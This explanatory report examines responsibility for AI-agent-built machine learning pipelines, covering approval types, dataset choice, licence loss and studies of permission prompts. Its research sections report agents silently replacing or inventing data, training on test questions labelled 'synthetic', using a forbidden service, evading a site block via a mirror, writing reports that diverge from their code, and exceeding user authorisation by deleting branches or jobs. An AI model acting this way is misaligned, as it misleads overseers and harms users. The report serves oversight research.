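# Who is responsible when a user approves an AI-generated machine learning pipeline?

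## What happens when a user asks an AI to build a machine learning pipeline and clicks "approve"?

A machine learning pipeline is the series of steps that produces a usable model, from obtaining, cleaning and splitting data to training and evaluation. For most of the field's history, people wrote the code for each step, sometimes with software that automated one part. Coding agents, which are AI systems that can write code, run commands, fetch data and start jobs, now carry out most of these steps when asked in ordinary English. The agent usually stops at some point to ask a person whether to continue. An approval is the person's recorded yes, which in many tools is a click or a typed word.

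After the user approves the pipeline, the data may turn out to be wrong for the purpose, or the code may delete files or run up a bill. The user, the user's employer, the maker of the tool and the publisher of the data might each be responsible, and the approval is only one of the facts that affect how to divide responsibility among them.

### The stages, and which of them an agent handles

Building a pipeline starts with dataset choice, which covers all the decisions that determine what a model learns from: source, version, licence, subset, labels and split. A label is the answer that goes with an example; for a past loan, it might be whether the borrower repaid. Cleaning removes duplicates, deals with missing values and puts the columns into a form the training code can read. Splitting sets some examples aside for testing the model. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its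 predictions fit the remaining examples, and evaluation measures how well it does on the ones set aside. If information from the test data reaches the training process, which is called data leakage, the measured performance is too high. Finally, somebody deploys the model for people or programs to use, and should keep monitoring how it behaves.

Execution here means running the generated code with real data, credentials, money or systems, and it can happen at nearly every stage. For example, a cleaning script runs on real files well before training begins.

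In 2025, agents covered this chain unevenly. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) mapped forty-five systems onto a six-stage version, from understanding the business problem to monitoring the finished model. Most of the systems concentrated on exploring data, drawing charts and building models, and neglected the beginning and end of the chain. More than 90% had no explicit mechanism for trust and safety. The tools of 2026 cover more of the chain, particularly the early step of finding data.

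### A training run for thirty cents

Hugging Face's tutorial *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (4 December 2025) is a simple, well-documented case. Hugging Face hosts models and datasets on a public site, the Hub, and rents out computing power. The tutorial introduces a package of instructions and scripts that lets a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, fine-tune language models, which means training an existing model further on new examples.

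The user first names a model and a dataset, in this example the small language model Qwen3-0.6B and a collection of competitive programming problems with solutions. The agent then picks the hardware and prepares a configuration for the user to review. It lists the cheapest suitable graphics processor at about $0.75 an hour, an estimated time of 20 minutes, an estimated cost of $0.30 and the name under which the finished model will appear. It also says that it will upload the model to the Hub automatically, and asks whether to submit.

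At this point the user can change the settings or ask for a trial on 100 examples. If the user agrees, the agent sends the job to Hugging Face's machines and returns a job number. The job runs unattended, so the user can close the terminal. When training finishes, the model appears on the Hub under the user's name. The job can create it there because the user has already supplied an access token with write permission for the account.

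So a single yes approves the spending, the run and the publication. The summary on the screen names the dataset but doesn't describe its contents. The agent can inspect a dataset beforehand, and Hugging Face recommends this because badly formatted data are the most common cause of failed training. The inspection looks at the format. For one training method, for example, it checks for columns named exactly "chosen" and "rejected".

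### ML Intern, an agent that also looks for the data

In the tutorial, a person at least typed the dataset's name, but Hugging Face's later agent, ML Intern, does not require that. Aymeric Roucher, one of its makers, said at the launch that it reads research papers, follows their citations, pulls datasets that the papers mention or that it finds on the Hub, and reformats them before training.

In *ML Intern in Practice*, Kumari (2026) asked an AI agent to build a model that sorts customer support tickets by type of issue. Kumari asked for "a public Hugging Face dataset" without naming one, and told the agent not to run any expensive training job without approval. The agent chose a customer support dataset of 26,872 rows in 11 categories and reported that 8.3% of the rows were duplicates. It wrote a training script, tested it on a small sample and fixed two errors before it stopped for approval,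 with a training plan and an expected cost of about $0.20. Before agreeing, Kumari asked it to check the setup for data leakage and other faults, and it reported that the setup was ready.

The finished model scored 100% on the test set. Kumari does not report that anyone removed the duplicates, so the training data may have contained copies of test examples, which would make the score too high. Kumari then asked the agent to make up harder examples, and these exposed weaknesses. For example, the model fixed on the word "refund" in a message that didn't ask for one. The agent then wrote the model's documentation, published the model and put up a working demonstration. It had handled every stage except setting the goal at the start and watching the model in real use at the end.

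How often Hugging Face's *ML Intern* asks for permission depends on how the user starts it. According to the project's README, typing the program's name alone opens an interactive session, in which the agent asks for approval before it launches jobs, creates sandboxes (separate machines for trying out code) or performs destructive operations. The README does not list choosing a dataset among these actions. If the user types a request after the program's name, the agent runs in headless mode and approves its own actions until it finishes or reaches a step limit, 300 by default. Only interactive mode therefore has a human in the loop after the initial command, meaning that at some point the system cannot proceed without a person's decision.

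For KDnuggets' *Getting Started with Hugging Face ML Intern*, Kanwal Mehreen asked the agent in both interactive and headless modes to find a dataset of film reviews and write a short script that loads it, without running any training. In interactive mode, the agent wrote the script and told the user how to run it. In headless mode, it wrote the script and then ran it to check that it worked. This did not break the instruction, since loading data is not training, but no one had requested or expected the script to be run. With only one run in each mode, the difference may be chance.

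Hugging Face has since added arrangements between these extremes. Programs can start ML Intern over the internet, and Hugging Face's *ML Intern API* documentation describes a spending cap, which is $5 unless the caller sets another figure. Actions that would normally need a person's consent are approved automatically while the estimated cost stays under the cap. If the next action would exceed it, the run pauses. By October 2026 the agent was also available in Hugging Face's chat service, where it asks for a budget before it spends anything, according to Sharma and Abid (2026) in *The model that didn't exist, so you made it yourself*. One of their projects used a large model to label 8,797 example requests and trained a much smaller model on them, for $16 of computing. Much of the training data was created after the project began.

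### Four things a person can approve

The word "approve" covers several different acts in these tools, and they differ in how much the person lets through.

Plan approval is consent to the agent's intended work before it starts. The user sees the whole plan, but the plan leaves details open, and circumstances can change after approval. For example, after Kumari accepted the training plan, Hugging Face's service rejected the job because the account had no credit. The agent moved the work to a free, slower machine, and Kumari then told it to proceed with "the approved plan" under tighter conditions.

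A permission prompt shows the user one command or file change just before the agent carries it out. The user sees exactly what is about to happen but perhaps not why, and a long session can produce many prompts. Users can often switch them off. Hugging Face's tutorial includes a command that sets approval requests to "never" in OpenAI's agent Codex, though only for a harmless installation check.

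When a user approves a paid job, they are approving the use of money and machine time. The tutorial's closing question most resembles this kind of approval. With a spending cap, the user agrees once to a sum, and the agent then makes its own decisions within it. The cap limits the computing charges from a mistake, but not how much the mistake might harm other people, because even a cheap job can train a harmful model.

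The fourth kind is used by software teams that keep their code in a shared repository. The agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague can read line by line before accepting it. On GitHub, the most widely used site for such repositories, a person may also have to click earlier to let automated workflows, such as tests, run on the change. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) says the site treats its own Copilot agent like an outside contributor. Workflows do not run on the agent's change until a person allows them, because they may have access to passwords and other secrets. In March 2026 GitHub let repository administrators drop that step, since waiting for the click slows the work down. Both steps are called approval, but allowing the tests to run is a smaller act than accepting the change.

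One click can approve several actions. A program or person who resumes a paused run through the ML Intern API must accept or refuse all the waiting actions together. Cancelling the agent's run afterwards does not stop training jobs it has already launched. Knowing that someone clicked "approve" is therefore not enough to know what they allowed, even if they read the request carefully.

### An invented lender

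The following invented case serves as an example throughout. An analyst at a small lender wants to predict which applicants will default on their loans. The analyst asks a coding agent to build a model but does not name any data. The agent finds a public dataset of past loans and writes code to clean it, split it, train a model and evaluate the result. It presents its plan and asks whether to go ahead. The analyst clicks "approve", the agent runs the code, and the resulting model scores well on the test data. The lender then starts using the model on real applicants and turns some of them down.

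Suppose whoever compiled the dataset counted borrowers who paid a month late as defaulters. As a result, the lender turns down applicants who would have repaid, and one of them complains.

### Accountability and the kinds of responsibility

People use "accountability" loosely, and the political scientist Mark Bovens has compared the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) proposes a narrow definition for judging the institutions of the European Union, which also works well for companies. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a superior, a court or an auditor, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, from a fine to a damaged reputation.

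People are most likely to leave out the last element. Bovens acknowledges that scholars disagree about whether it belongs in the definition, but argues that it does, because the possibility of consequences, even if nobody ever imposes them, separates being held to account from merely handing over information. Transparency alone is not enough for a similar reason. Even if the lender published its code and the name of its dataset, nobody would be obliged to answer the refused applicant's questions about them.

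Under this definition, the analyst is accountable to a manager, and the lender perhaps to a regulator or a court. The agent does not fit the role of actor because, although it can produce an explanation of its steps on request, it cannot pay a fine or lose a job. Accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct, whereas the analyst approves the pipeline before it runs. The approval is therefore something else the analyst may later have to explain, and it does not by itself relieve anyone of the duty to explain the rest.

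Being accountable is also different from being responsible, a word with at least four meanings that the lender's case helps to distinguish. Causal responsibility belongs to whatever helped bring about the outcome. Here that includes the compiler's odd way of counting, the agent's search, the analyst's click and the lender's decision to use the model. Both people and things can be causally responsible, and finding a cause does not settle whether anyone did wrong.

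Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. It usually depends on what people knew or could have found out, and on whether they could have acted differently. The analyst looks careless if the first page of the dataset's documentation explained the late payments, but may deserve little blame for approving the pipeline if no documentation mentioned them.

Role responsibility means the duties that come with a position. If the lender has a head of credit risk whose job includes checking every model before use, that person had a duty to check this one, even without having written any code or seen the agent's request. A small lender may never have given anyone that job, in which case management probably had a duty to assign it.

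Legal responsibility is whatever the law imposes on a person or an organisation, including liability, which is a duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. It doesn't always coincide with blame. A court might order the lender to compensate the applicant even though everyone at the lender acted sensibly, and an analyst who approved the plan without reading it might deserve blame even though no law forbids doing so.

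## Who actually chooses the dataset?

In the lender's case, the compiler of the dataset defined "default", a publisher put the dataset online, and the agent found it, so each made part of the choice. How much of the choice the user makes depends mainly on how the request is worded and whether the agent keeps using the data it started with.

### Eight decisions in one choice

The most visible decision is which dataset the model learns from. Publishers correct and extend their datasets, so someone also has to choose a version. Code that loads a dataset by name from a site such as the Hugging Face Hub normally downloads the current version unless it specifies an older one. The licence determines what users may do with the data, such as whether a company may use them commercially. If the data describe identifiable people, someone also has to decide whether this use is acceptable, in addition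 to meeting any legal requirements.

Fit is how closely the examples resemble the cases the model will be used on. Accurate records of loans from another country, or from before a recession, may still be a poor guide to next month's applicants. The subset is the rows and columns that the training code reads, which may be far fewer than the dataset contains. Someone also has to define the labels and decide which examples to hold back for testing.

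The table shows who normally makes each decision in three situations.

| Decision | The user names the dataset | The user names only the task | The agent changes the data midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | User | Agent | Agent |
| Version | Publisher, if the code downloads the latest copy | Publisher, if the code downloads the latest copy | Agent, or the publisher of the replacement |
| Licence | Publisher sets it; the user can check it beforehand | Publisher sets it; the user can check only once the agent has named the dataset | New terms may apply after the user has checked the old ones |
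| Personal data | Compiler collects them; user decides to use them | Compiler collects them; agent decides to use them | Agent |
| Fit to the population | User | Agent, from the dataset's description | Agent; an earlier judgement may no longer hold |
| Subset | User if the request sets one, otherwise agent | Agent | Agent |
| Labels | Compiler | Compiler, or agent if it labels or invents examples | Agent, if it labels or invents examples |
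| Split | Publisher if the data come ready split, otherwise agent | Publisher if the data come ready split, otherwise agent | Agent |

A user can take over most of these decisions by writing them into the request, but has to know that they exist.

### When the user names the dataset

The confirmation in Hugging Face's thirty-cent training run includes the dataset's name but not its version or number of examples. A separate validation step checks whether the dataset's format works with each training method. In the tutorial's example, a dataset of conversations is "READY" for ordinary fine-tuning because it has a correctly formatted "messages" column, but "INCOMPATIBLE" with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers because two columns are missing. Neither the confirmation nor the validation covers the dataset's licence, the consent of the people whose words it contains, or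 its suitability for the user's purpose, so a file of stolen private messages would also be "READY" if its columns had the right format.

The same tutorial gives a small example of an agent helping to decide labels. If a user's columns are named "good_response" and "bad_response", the agent can write code that maps them to the names the training method expects. Those names leave little room for error, but if the columns were named "A" and "B", the agent's mapping would determine which answers the model learned to prefer.

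### When the user names only the task

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how two AI systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose among several datasets. Both systems plan experiments, run them and write up the results as a paper. To exclude anything the systems might remember from the internet, the researchers invented a puzzle in which a model has to learn which rows of coloured shapes follow a hidden rule. They built 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless five-letter names and shuffled the list for every run. The system had to choose four datasets from the list, which also showed a supposed best score by earlier methods for each one. These scores were higher for the easier datasets.

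Agent Laboratory explicitly selected datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it chose the first four on the list. With the earlier scores removed from the prompt, it made 927 selections and chose the first four in 79.6% of them. Random selection of four datasets would produce that set about once in 4,845 draws.

The AI Scientist v2 chose the easiest datasets more often when the prompt included scores. Without scores, it chose about evenly from five levels of difficulty, with 18.0% of its choices at the easiest level. With scores, that share rose to 47.1%. Although the prompt told the system to name datasets, only 350 of 1,000 research plans did so when the prompt included scores, and only 308 when it did not. A person who approved one of the other plans would not have approved a specific dataset. When a plan named no dataset, the system occasionally made up data.

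The test was artificial because the names carried no information and there was no documentation to read. An agent searching a public site can at least compare descriptions. But search results also come as a list, and a dataset's position is a bad reason to train on it.

Both systems date from 2025 or earlier and use models that are now old. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) let newer agents find their own data. Each agent received a small language model, a test on which to raise the model's score, one graphics processor for ten hours and internet access, but no training data or starter code. The agents could use any data except the test questions.

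In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make a model better at writing Python functions. It searched the web for a particular collection of programming exercises by name, wrote a filter to remove problems that appeared in the test, and began training on 203,178 examples. The command timed out after nearly six hours, with 38% of the training done. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, and used 30,000 for its final attempt. So the time limit largely determined the subset, and no person took part in the decision.

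One of the tests, which measures how well a model calls software functions, is on the Hugging Face Hub with its test questions in a subset called "train". Another agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, trained three of the four base models on these questions. According to Rank and colleagues, it often failed to recognise what the subset contained. The publisher contributed to the mistake by giving the subset a misleading name, and a person asked to approve training on it would probably have missed the problem too.

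An AI judge that examined other agents' code and data raised 23 flags for training on test material, across five of them. Some agents had copied test questions into their scripts and described them as "synthetic" examples. Opus 4.6 once used a public dataset for training that contained problems derived from the test. A user could have discovered this only by tracing where the dataset came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no flags, so this behaviour is not inevitable.

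Once an agent has chosen its data, it may be unlikely to reconsider. In a pilot study, Luo and colleagues found that Agent Laboratory never changed its selection later in the work. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence about newer agents. It compares the step-by-step work of people and two agents, OpenAI's Codex and a search system called MLEvolve, on seven contests from Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions. Work on the data made up about 9% of the activity for people and for both agents, but the agents replaced the pretrained model they had started from about a tenth as often as people did. The strongest human competitors went back to an earlier approach in 9% of the versions where they could have done so, while Codex did so once in 658. Kaggle supplies the data for each contest, so the study did not test the choice of a source. If agents treat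 datasets as they treat models and methods, a user has the best chance of influencing the choice before the first download.

### When the agent changes the data midway

An agent can also replace or cut the data after work has begun. Luo and colleagues found this in an experiment designed to detect data leakage. They flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so that even a perfect model should score only about 80% or 70%, and ran each system 20 times. In one run, Agent Laboratory used only part of the supplied data and scored 71% where the ceiling was 70%. In another, it created a synthetic dataset and logged faster training or prototyping as the reason. It did not mention the change in either of the resulting papers.

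The AI Scientist v2 cut the data or made up its own in five of its 20 runs, and in three of those it reported a perfect score. Its papers also sometimes left this out, so readers would have believed that the scores came from the supplied datasets. In all these cases the real data were on the machine and the prompt included code for loading them, so the systems did not have to change the data. The researchers also found that logs and code help an auditor find such problems.

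In *PostTrainBench*, GPT-5.1 Codex Max was training a model for creative writing under a rule against using OpenAI's paid service to generate examples. About two and a half hours in, the agent noted the rule and decided to filter open datasets instead. Several training attempts then produced garbled text, and with about three hours left, it generated examples through the forbidden service. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text the agent could still use. If a user had approved the plan to filter open datasets, that approval would not have covered the data the agent ended up using.

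An agent can also mistake part of a dataset for the whole. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as agents on files of between 2.6 and 5.6 million unlabelled items. The agents had to label every item, but their budget was too small to run a large model on each one. They could write rules, or label a sample and train a small model on it. In that case the agent produced the training labels, rather than a person compiling a dataset. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened the file, and its tool displayed 49 lines with a notice that there were more. The agent concluded that the file had 49 items, labelled those and marked the task complete.

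Agents do sometimes report a change. In the same study, GLM 5.3 Flash had to detect text written by AI, and the researchers had blocked sites that offered the answers or models trained on them. The agent got around the block by using a mirror site to download a detector trained partly on the test dataset. In its closing summary, it named the detector's training data and explained that it had used the mirror because Hugging Face was blocked, so anyone who read the summary would have known where the detector came from.

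Nobody seems to have measured how often current agents replace training data without saying so. The closest figures come from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which examined 800 runs on 100 research tasks from seven scientific fields, using agents that ran on models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 72.1% of the runs the code differed from the method in the agent's report, and in 60.5% the report contained claims that could not be traced to anything the agent had run. These percentages cover every sort of mismatch, including many unrelated to data. They are also approximate, because an AI judge assessed the runs, and it agreed well but not perfectly with human experts on a sample of 50.

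Stronger models invented results less often. The judge found made-up results in three of the 100 runs by Opus 4.8 and 36 of the 100 by Qwen 3.7 Max. Unsupported claims, however, were about equally common in all eight combinations of model and software. In one run, an agent had to learn the solutions of an equation from training data. It found the exact solution in the task's README, submitted that as its answer and never opened the training data. A plan that named the dataset would have misrepresented how the agent got its result, even though the dataset existed and the agent had access to it.

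Data sources can also fail without an error message. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested agents that answer questions by querying online data services, and 94 of 192 sessions ended with an empty result. In one example, the agent searched for "information security", then "security", then "cybersecurity", but the service recognised only "it". Agents tried another term before answering in 11 of the 94 sessions, and none of these attempts found the data. Agents expressed some doubt in most answers, but in 12% of cases they made up a figure. That rate can't be applied to pipelines, because assembling training data is a different task, but the study shows that an agent may invent data when a search comes back empty.

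A team can require a person's approval at this point. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open language models, describes how agents convert public datasets into a common format. A program called a validator checks the format of examples from each dataset. If more than 90% pass, the team uses the dataset as it is. Otherwise, the agent writes a small conversion program just for that dataset. The developers noticed that when most of a dataset fails, the easiest solution for an agent is to loosen the validator, so they don't let agents change its rules without explicit human approval. This requirement protects the format and doesn't address consent or fit, but it makes a person approve a decision about data, which a request to approve hardware and cost does not.

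### How licence information gets lost

The licence shown beside a dataset may be wrong. The creators usually state their terms in a paper or on a project page. Somebody else may then upload a copy to a public site and choose the wrong licence from a menu, or leave the field blank. Another person may merge the copy with other datasets and give the mixture a new licence. A developer may train a model on the mixture and publish it under different terms again, and someone building an application may look only at the model's page. An agent that reads the licence field on that page repeats any mistake made earlier.

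*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) examined the first part of this chain by auditing more than 1,800 text datasets. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the datasets had no stated licence, and the error rate in licence labels was above 50%. The wrong labels were often more permissive than the creators' own terms. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences from datasets through models to applications, covering 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, developers dropped restrictive conditions by publishing the application under permissive terms. These studies compared licences and did not establish how often anyone broke the law, but they show that a permissive licence on a model or an application is weak evidence about the terms attached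 to the underlying data.

Even when the stated licences are correct, they vary between datasets that an agent might treat as interchangeable. Sonthalia and colleagues used three public datasets, each under a different licence. Two of the licences permit commercial use. The third excludes it and covers MAVE, a collection of attributes from Amazon product listings. An online shop that asked an agent to extract product details might well end up with MAVE, since it suits the task closely.

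Some toolmakers leave users to check the dataset licences. *MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for training and testing agents on more than 200 Kaggle competitions. The system downloads the competition data automatically, but the paper makes users "solely responsible" for reviewing and following each dataset's licence. The makers supply a file with links to every competition's terms. A separate disclaimer restricts the collection to non-commercial use and offers no guarantee of accuracy. The makers promise a permissive licence for the framework itself, so someone who read only that licence could easily misunderstand the terms that apply to the data.

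MLE-Dojo makes several other data decisions for the user. It selects the competitions, and because Kaggle rarely publishes the answers to its test sets, it provides scripts that divide the original training data into new training and test sets. Leaving the user to check the licence is partly justified, since a toolmaker can't know whether a particular user has a commercial purpose. This works reasonably well when the user picks from a fixed list with links to the terms, but much less well when an agent finds the data itself, because the user would have to check the licence of a dataset whose name they might learn only after the download. None of this settles whether such a clause would protect a toolmaker in court.

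Toolmakers can do some of this checking themselves. Before releasing their collection of Kaggle notebooks, Yan and colleagues checked each notebook's licence, included its code only if the licence was permissive, and recorded the result in the release. A coding agent could similarly record the licence of every dataset it downloads, although the record would be only as reliable as the licence information the agent found.

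### What the lender's analyst chose, saw and never learned

The analyst asked for a model that predicts default, which set the goal but settled none of the eight data decisions. Suppose the agent's plan then listed the dataset's name, the number of rows, a random 80/20 train-test split, and an estimated cost. The analyst saw the source and the split and changed neither. The number of rows reveals little about which borrowers the data describes.

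The plan did not mention the dataset's version, its licence or the personal data in it. The agent's code would download whatever copy the publisher currently offered. If the publisher later corrected the rule for late payments, the lender might not be able to tell which rule its model had learned. The borrowers in the records may not have expected a company they had never dealt with to use their repayment history, and nothing on the screen would prompt the analyst to consider that.

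The dataset's fit to the task was also hidden, as is typical with credit data. A dataset of past loans contains only people whom some lender accepted, so it doesn't show how refused applicants would have repaid, yet the new model will be used to assess everyone who applies. The test score cannot reveal this weakness, because the test examples come from the same group of accepted borrowers.

The harm came from the dataset's labels. The analyst wrote "default", and the agent matched it to a column with the same name. The lender might use the word to mean three months without payment, but the dataset's compiler had applied it after one month. Because the test labels followed the compiler's rule too, the model's good score showed only that it had learned to reproduce that rule.

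The agent might also have changed the data after the analyst clicked "approve". If the full file loaded slowly, the agent might have kept only the first 50,000 rows. If the file was sorted from oldest to newest, the model would then have learned only from the oldest loans. The analyst would not have found out unless the agent reported the change or someone read the code.

If the analyst had named the dataset in the request, the analyst would have been the one who chose the source and judged whether it was suitable, but the compiler's definition of "default" would have been just as hard to see. The analyst could have asked the agent how the dataset defined the term, which would have helped if the documentation contained the answer. If the lender had kept records of its own past loans, the analyst could have told the agent to use those, and the lender's staff would have known what "default"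 meant in them.

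## What does clicking "approve" accomplish?

Clicking "approve" might authorise an action, inform the person about it, catch errors, create a record and shift blame. The record may not prove that the person decided anything, and the blame may not belong with whoever clicked. The first three are easier to examine, because they depend on what the agent is allowed to do after the click and what the person saw and noticed before it.

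### What the click authorises

Approval works in a narrow technical sense, since the command does not run without it. How much the user consents to by approving is harder to work out.

Anthropic faced this problem when it built an automated check to replace the human approver in Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work in a code repository). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

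The check follows the rule that anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It still missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded what the user had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but mistook something the user had said or approved earlier for consent. Under the same rule, the lender's analyst authorised a particular dataset by approving a plan that named it, not by asking for a model that predicts default.

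Users also give permission in bulk. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. For 43% of users, the rule covered anything run through an interpreter such as Python. Machine learning pipelines consist largely of Python scripts, so such a rule lets the agent clean and split the data and train a model without asking again. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off altogether.

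On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user. Many users therefore see few permission prompts unless they choose to keep them.

### What the person learns from the request

The command in a permission prompt may reveal little about its effects. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, 31 of 290 problem reports involved an approval request that gave the user too little information. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but anyone who approves it authorises everything in the script. Similarly, a user who approves a command to run a training script may not see which dataset it uses, because the dataset's name may appear only inside the script.

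Many people do not read the whole request. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. Some respondents looked mainly at one part of the request, such as the file name. These habits are self-reported, so the share who read carefully is probably lower than 47.7%.

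People who check an agent's code carefully may still pay little attention to its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, such as installing software or reading sensitive files. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers were most likely to do this for actions that used the internet or an outside service (36%), and least likely for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%). Downloading a public dataset is in the category they examined least.

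Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of one. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, but the survey can't establish the cause.

Showing people more information, the obvious remedy, has had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with an agent that uses a web browser. The first study used a display that listed every step. Participants found it long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the answer. Ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes ended in a wrong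 answer.

The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

### Catching dangerous commands

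Anthropic's figures from August 2026 are the most direct evidence on whether permission prompts catch errors. Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. Since an approval rate does not show how many approved commands were dangerous, the company also ran an experiment.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

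Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People had approved 800 of those, and they stopped only six that the check had allowed. Both the check and the people allowed the remaining 110.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and five are dangerous. The table shows how many of the five each reviewer would stop on average.

| Reviewer | Share of dangerous commands stopped | Expected number stopped out of five |
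|---|---|---|
| Testers early in a session | About 17% | 0.85 |
| Testers overall | 13.6% | 0.68 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | About 5% | 0.25 |
| Automated check | 89% | 4.45 |

A person with the testers' overall rate would let through more than four of the five dangerous commands. Someone who answered all 1,000 prompts in one session would spend nearly all of it past the fiftieth, so 0.25 may be the more realistic figure. At that rate, the person would stop one of the 20 dangerous commands in four such sessions. The automated check would also block some harmless commands. In Anthropic's earlier test on 10,000 real actions by its own employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4%, which would be about four of the 995 harmless requests here.

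The testers in the experiment may have been less careful than they would be at work, because they used an environment set up for the study and had none of their own files or money to lose. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous would have run, and nothing else in the session gave testers a reason for suspicion. People who click quickly get through more prompts, which may partly explain the drop after 50 prompts. Anthropic makes the tool and used the results to justify replacing the prompts, so it had an interest in the outcome.

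For machine learning pipelines, the study's most important limit is that it tested commands, not datasets. The commands were visibly dangerous, but a request to download a badly labelled dataset looks the same as a request to download a good one, so people would probably be even worse at stopping the bad request.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automated check in real sessions from May and June 2026, using accounts whose owners had agreed to let it analyse their data. For sessions that its safety system had already flagged, it used a model to grade how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check.

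These percentages do not show how common such harm is across all sessions, because the comparison included only sessions that the safety system had flagged. Users were also not randomly assigned to the two modes, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing different work.

### Automation bias and habituation

Automation bias and habituation help explain why people approve things they should refuse. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Habituation is the weakening of a response through repetition, as when people stop reading a security warning they have dismissed many times.

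Automation bias can affect someone's first approval, while habituation takes time. Habituation could explain why the testers' refusal rate fell from 17% to 5%. But about 83% of them approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so repetition within the session can't explain most of the failures. Some testers may already have been used to clicking through such prompts.

In a study by Salerno and colleagues, a third of the practitioners who responded said that they too had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeats the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

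People can also review code less carefully because a check has passed. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

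Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. More skilled programmers did better, but frequent users of agents did not. A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, though perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks immediately after one where the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

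In the lender's case, the model's good test score could reassure the analyst as a passing check would, even though the test labels used the compiler's definition of default.

### The case for approving quickly

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. If five of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only those five will approve 99.5%, which is more than Claude Code's users approve. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Careful reading also takes time. At half a minute each, 1,000 prompts would take more than eight hours.

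It makes sense, then, for people to save their attention for the requests that matter, and many say they do. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests.

An experiment with people outside the software industry suggests that approval can work much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve or refuse every action, each described in plain language. They blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

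That is more than four times the refusal rate among Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants saw few prompts, could easily understand them, and had reason to refuse more than a third of them. We can't tell from the experiment which of these differences mattered most, and the actions were also different. People were more tolerant of minor oversteps. Of the 34 in this group, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

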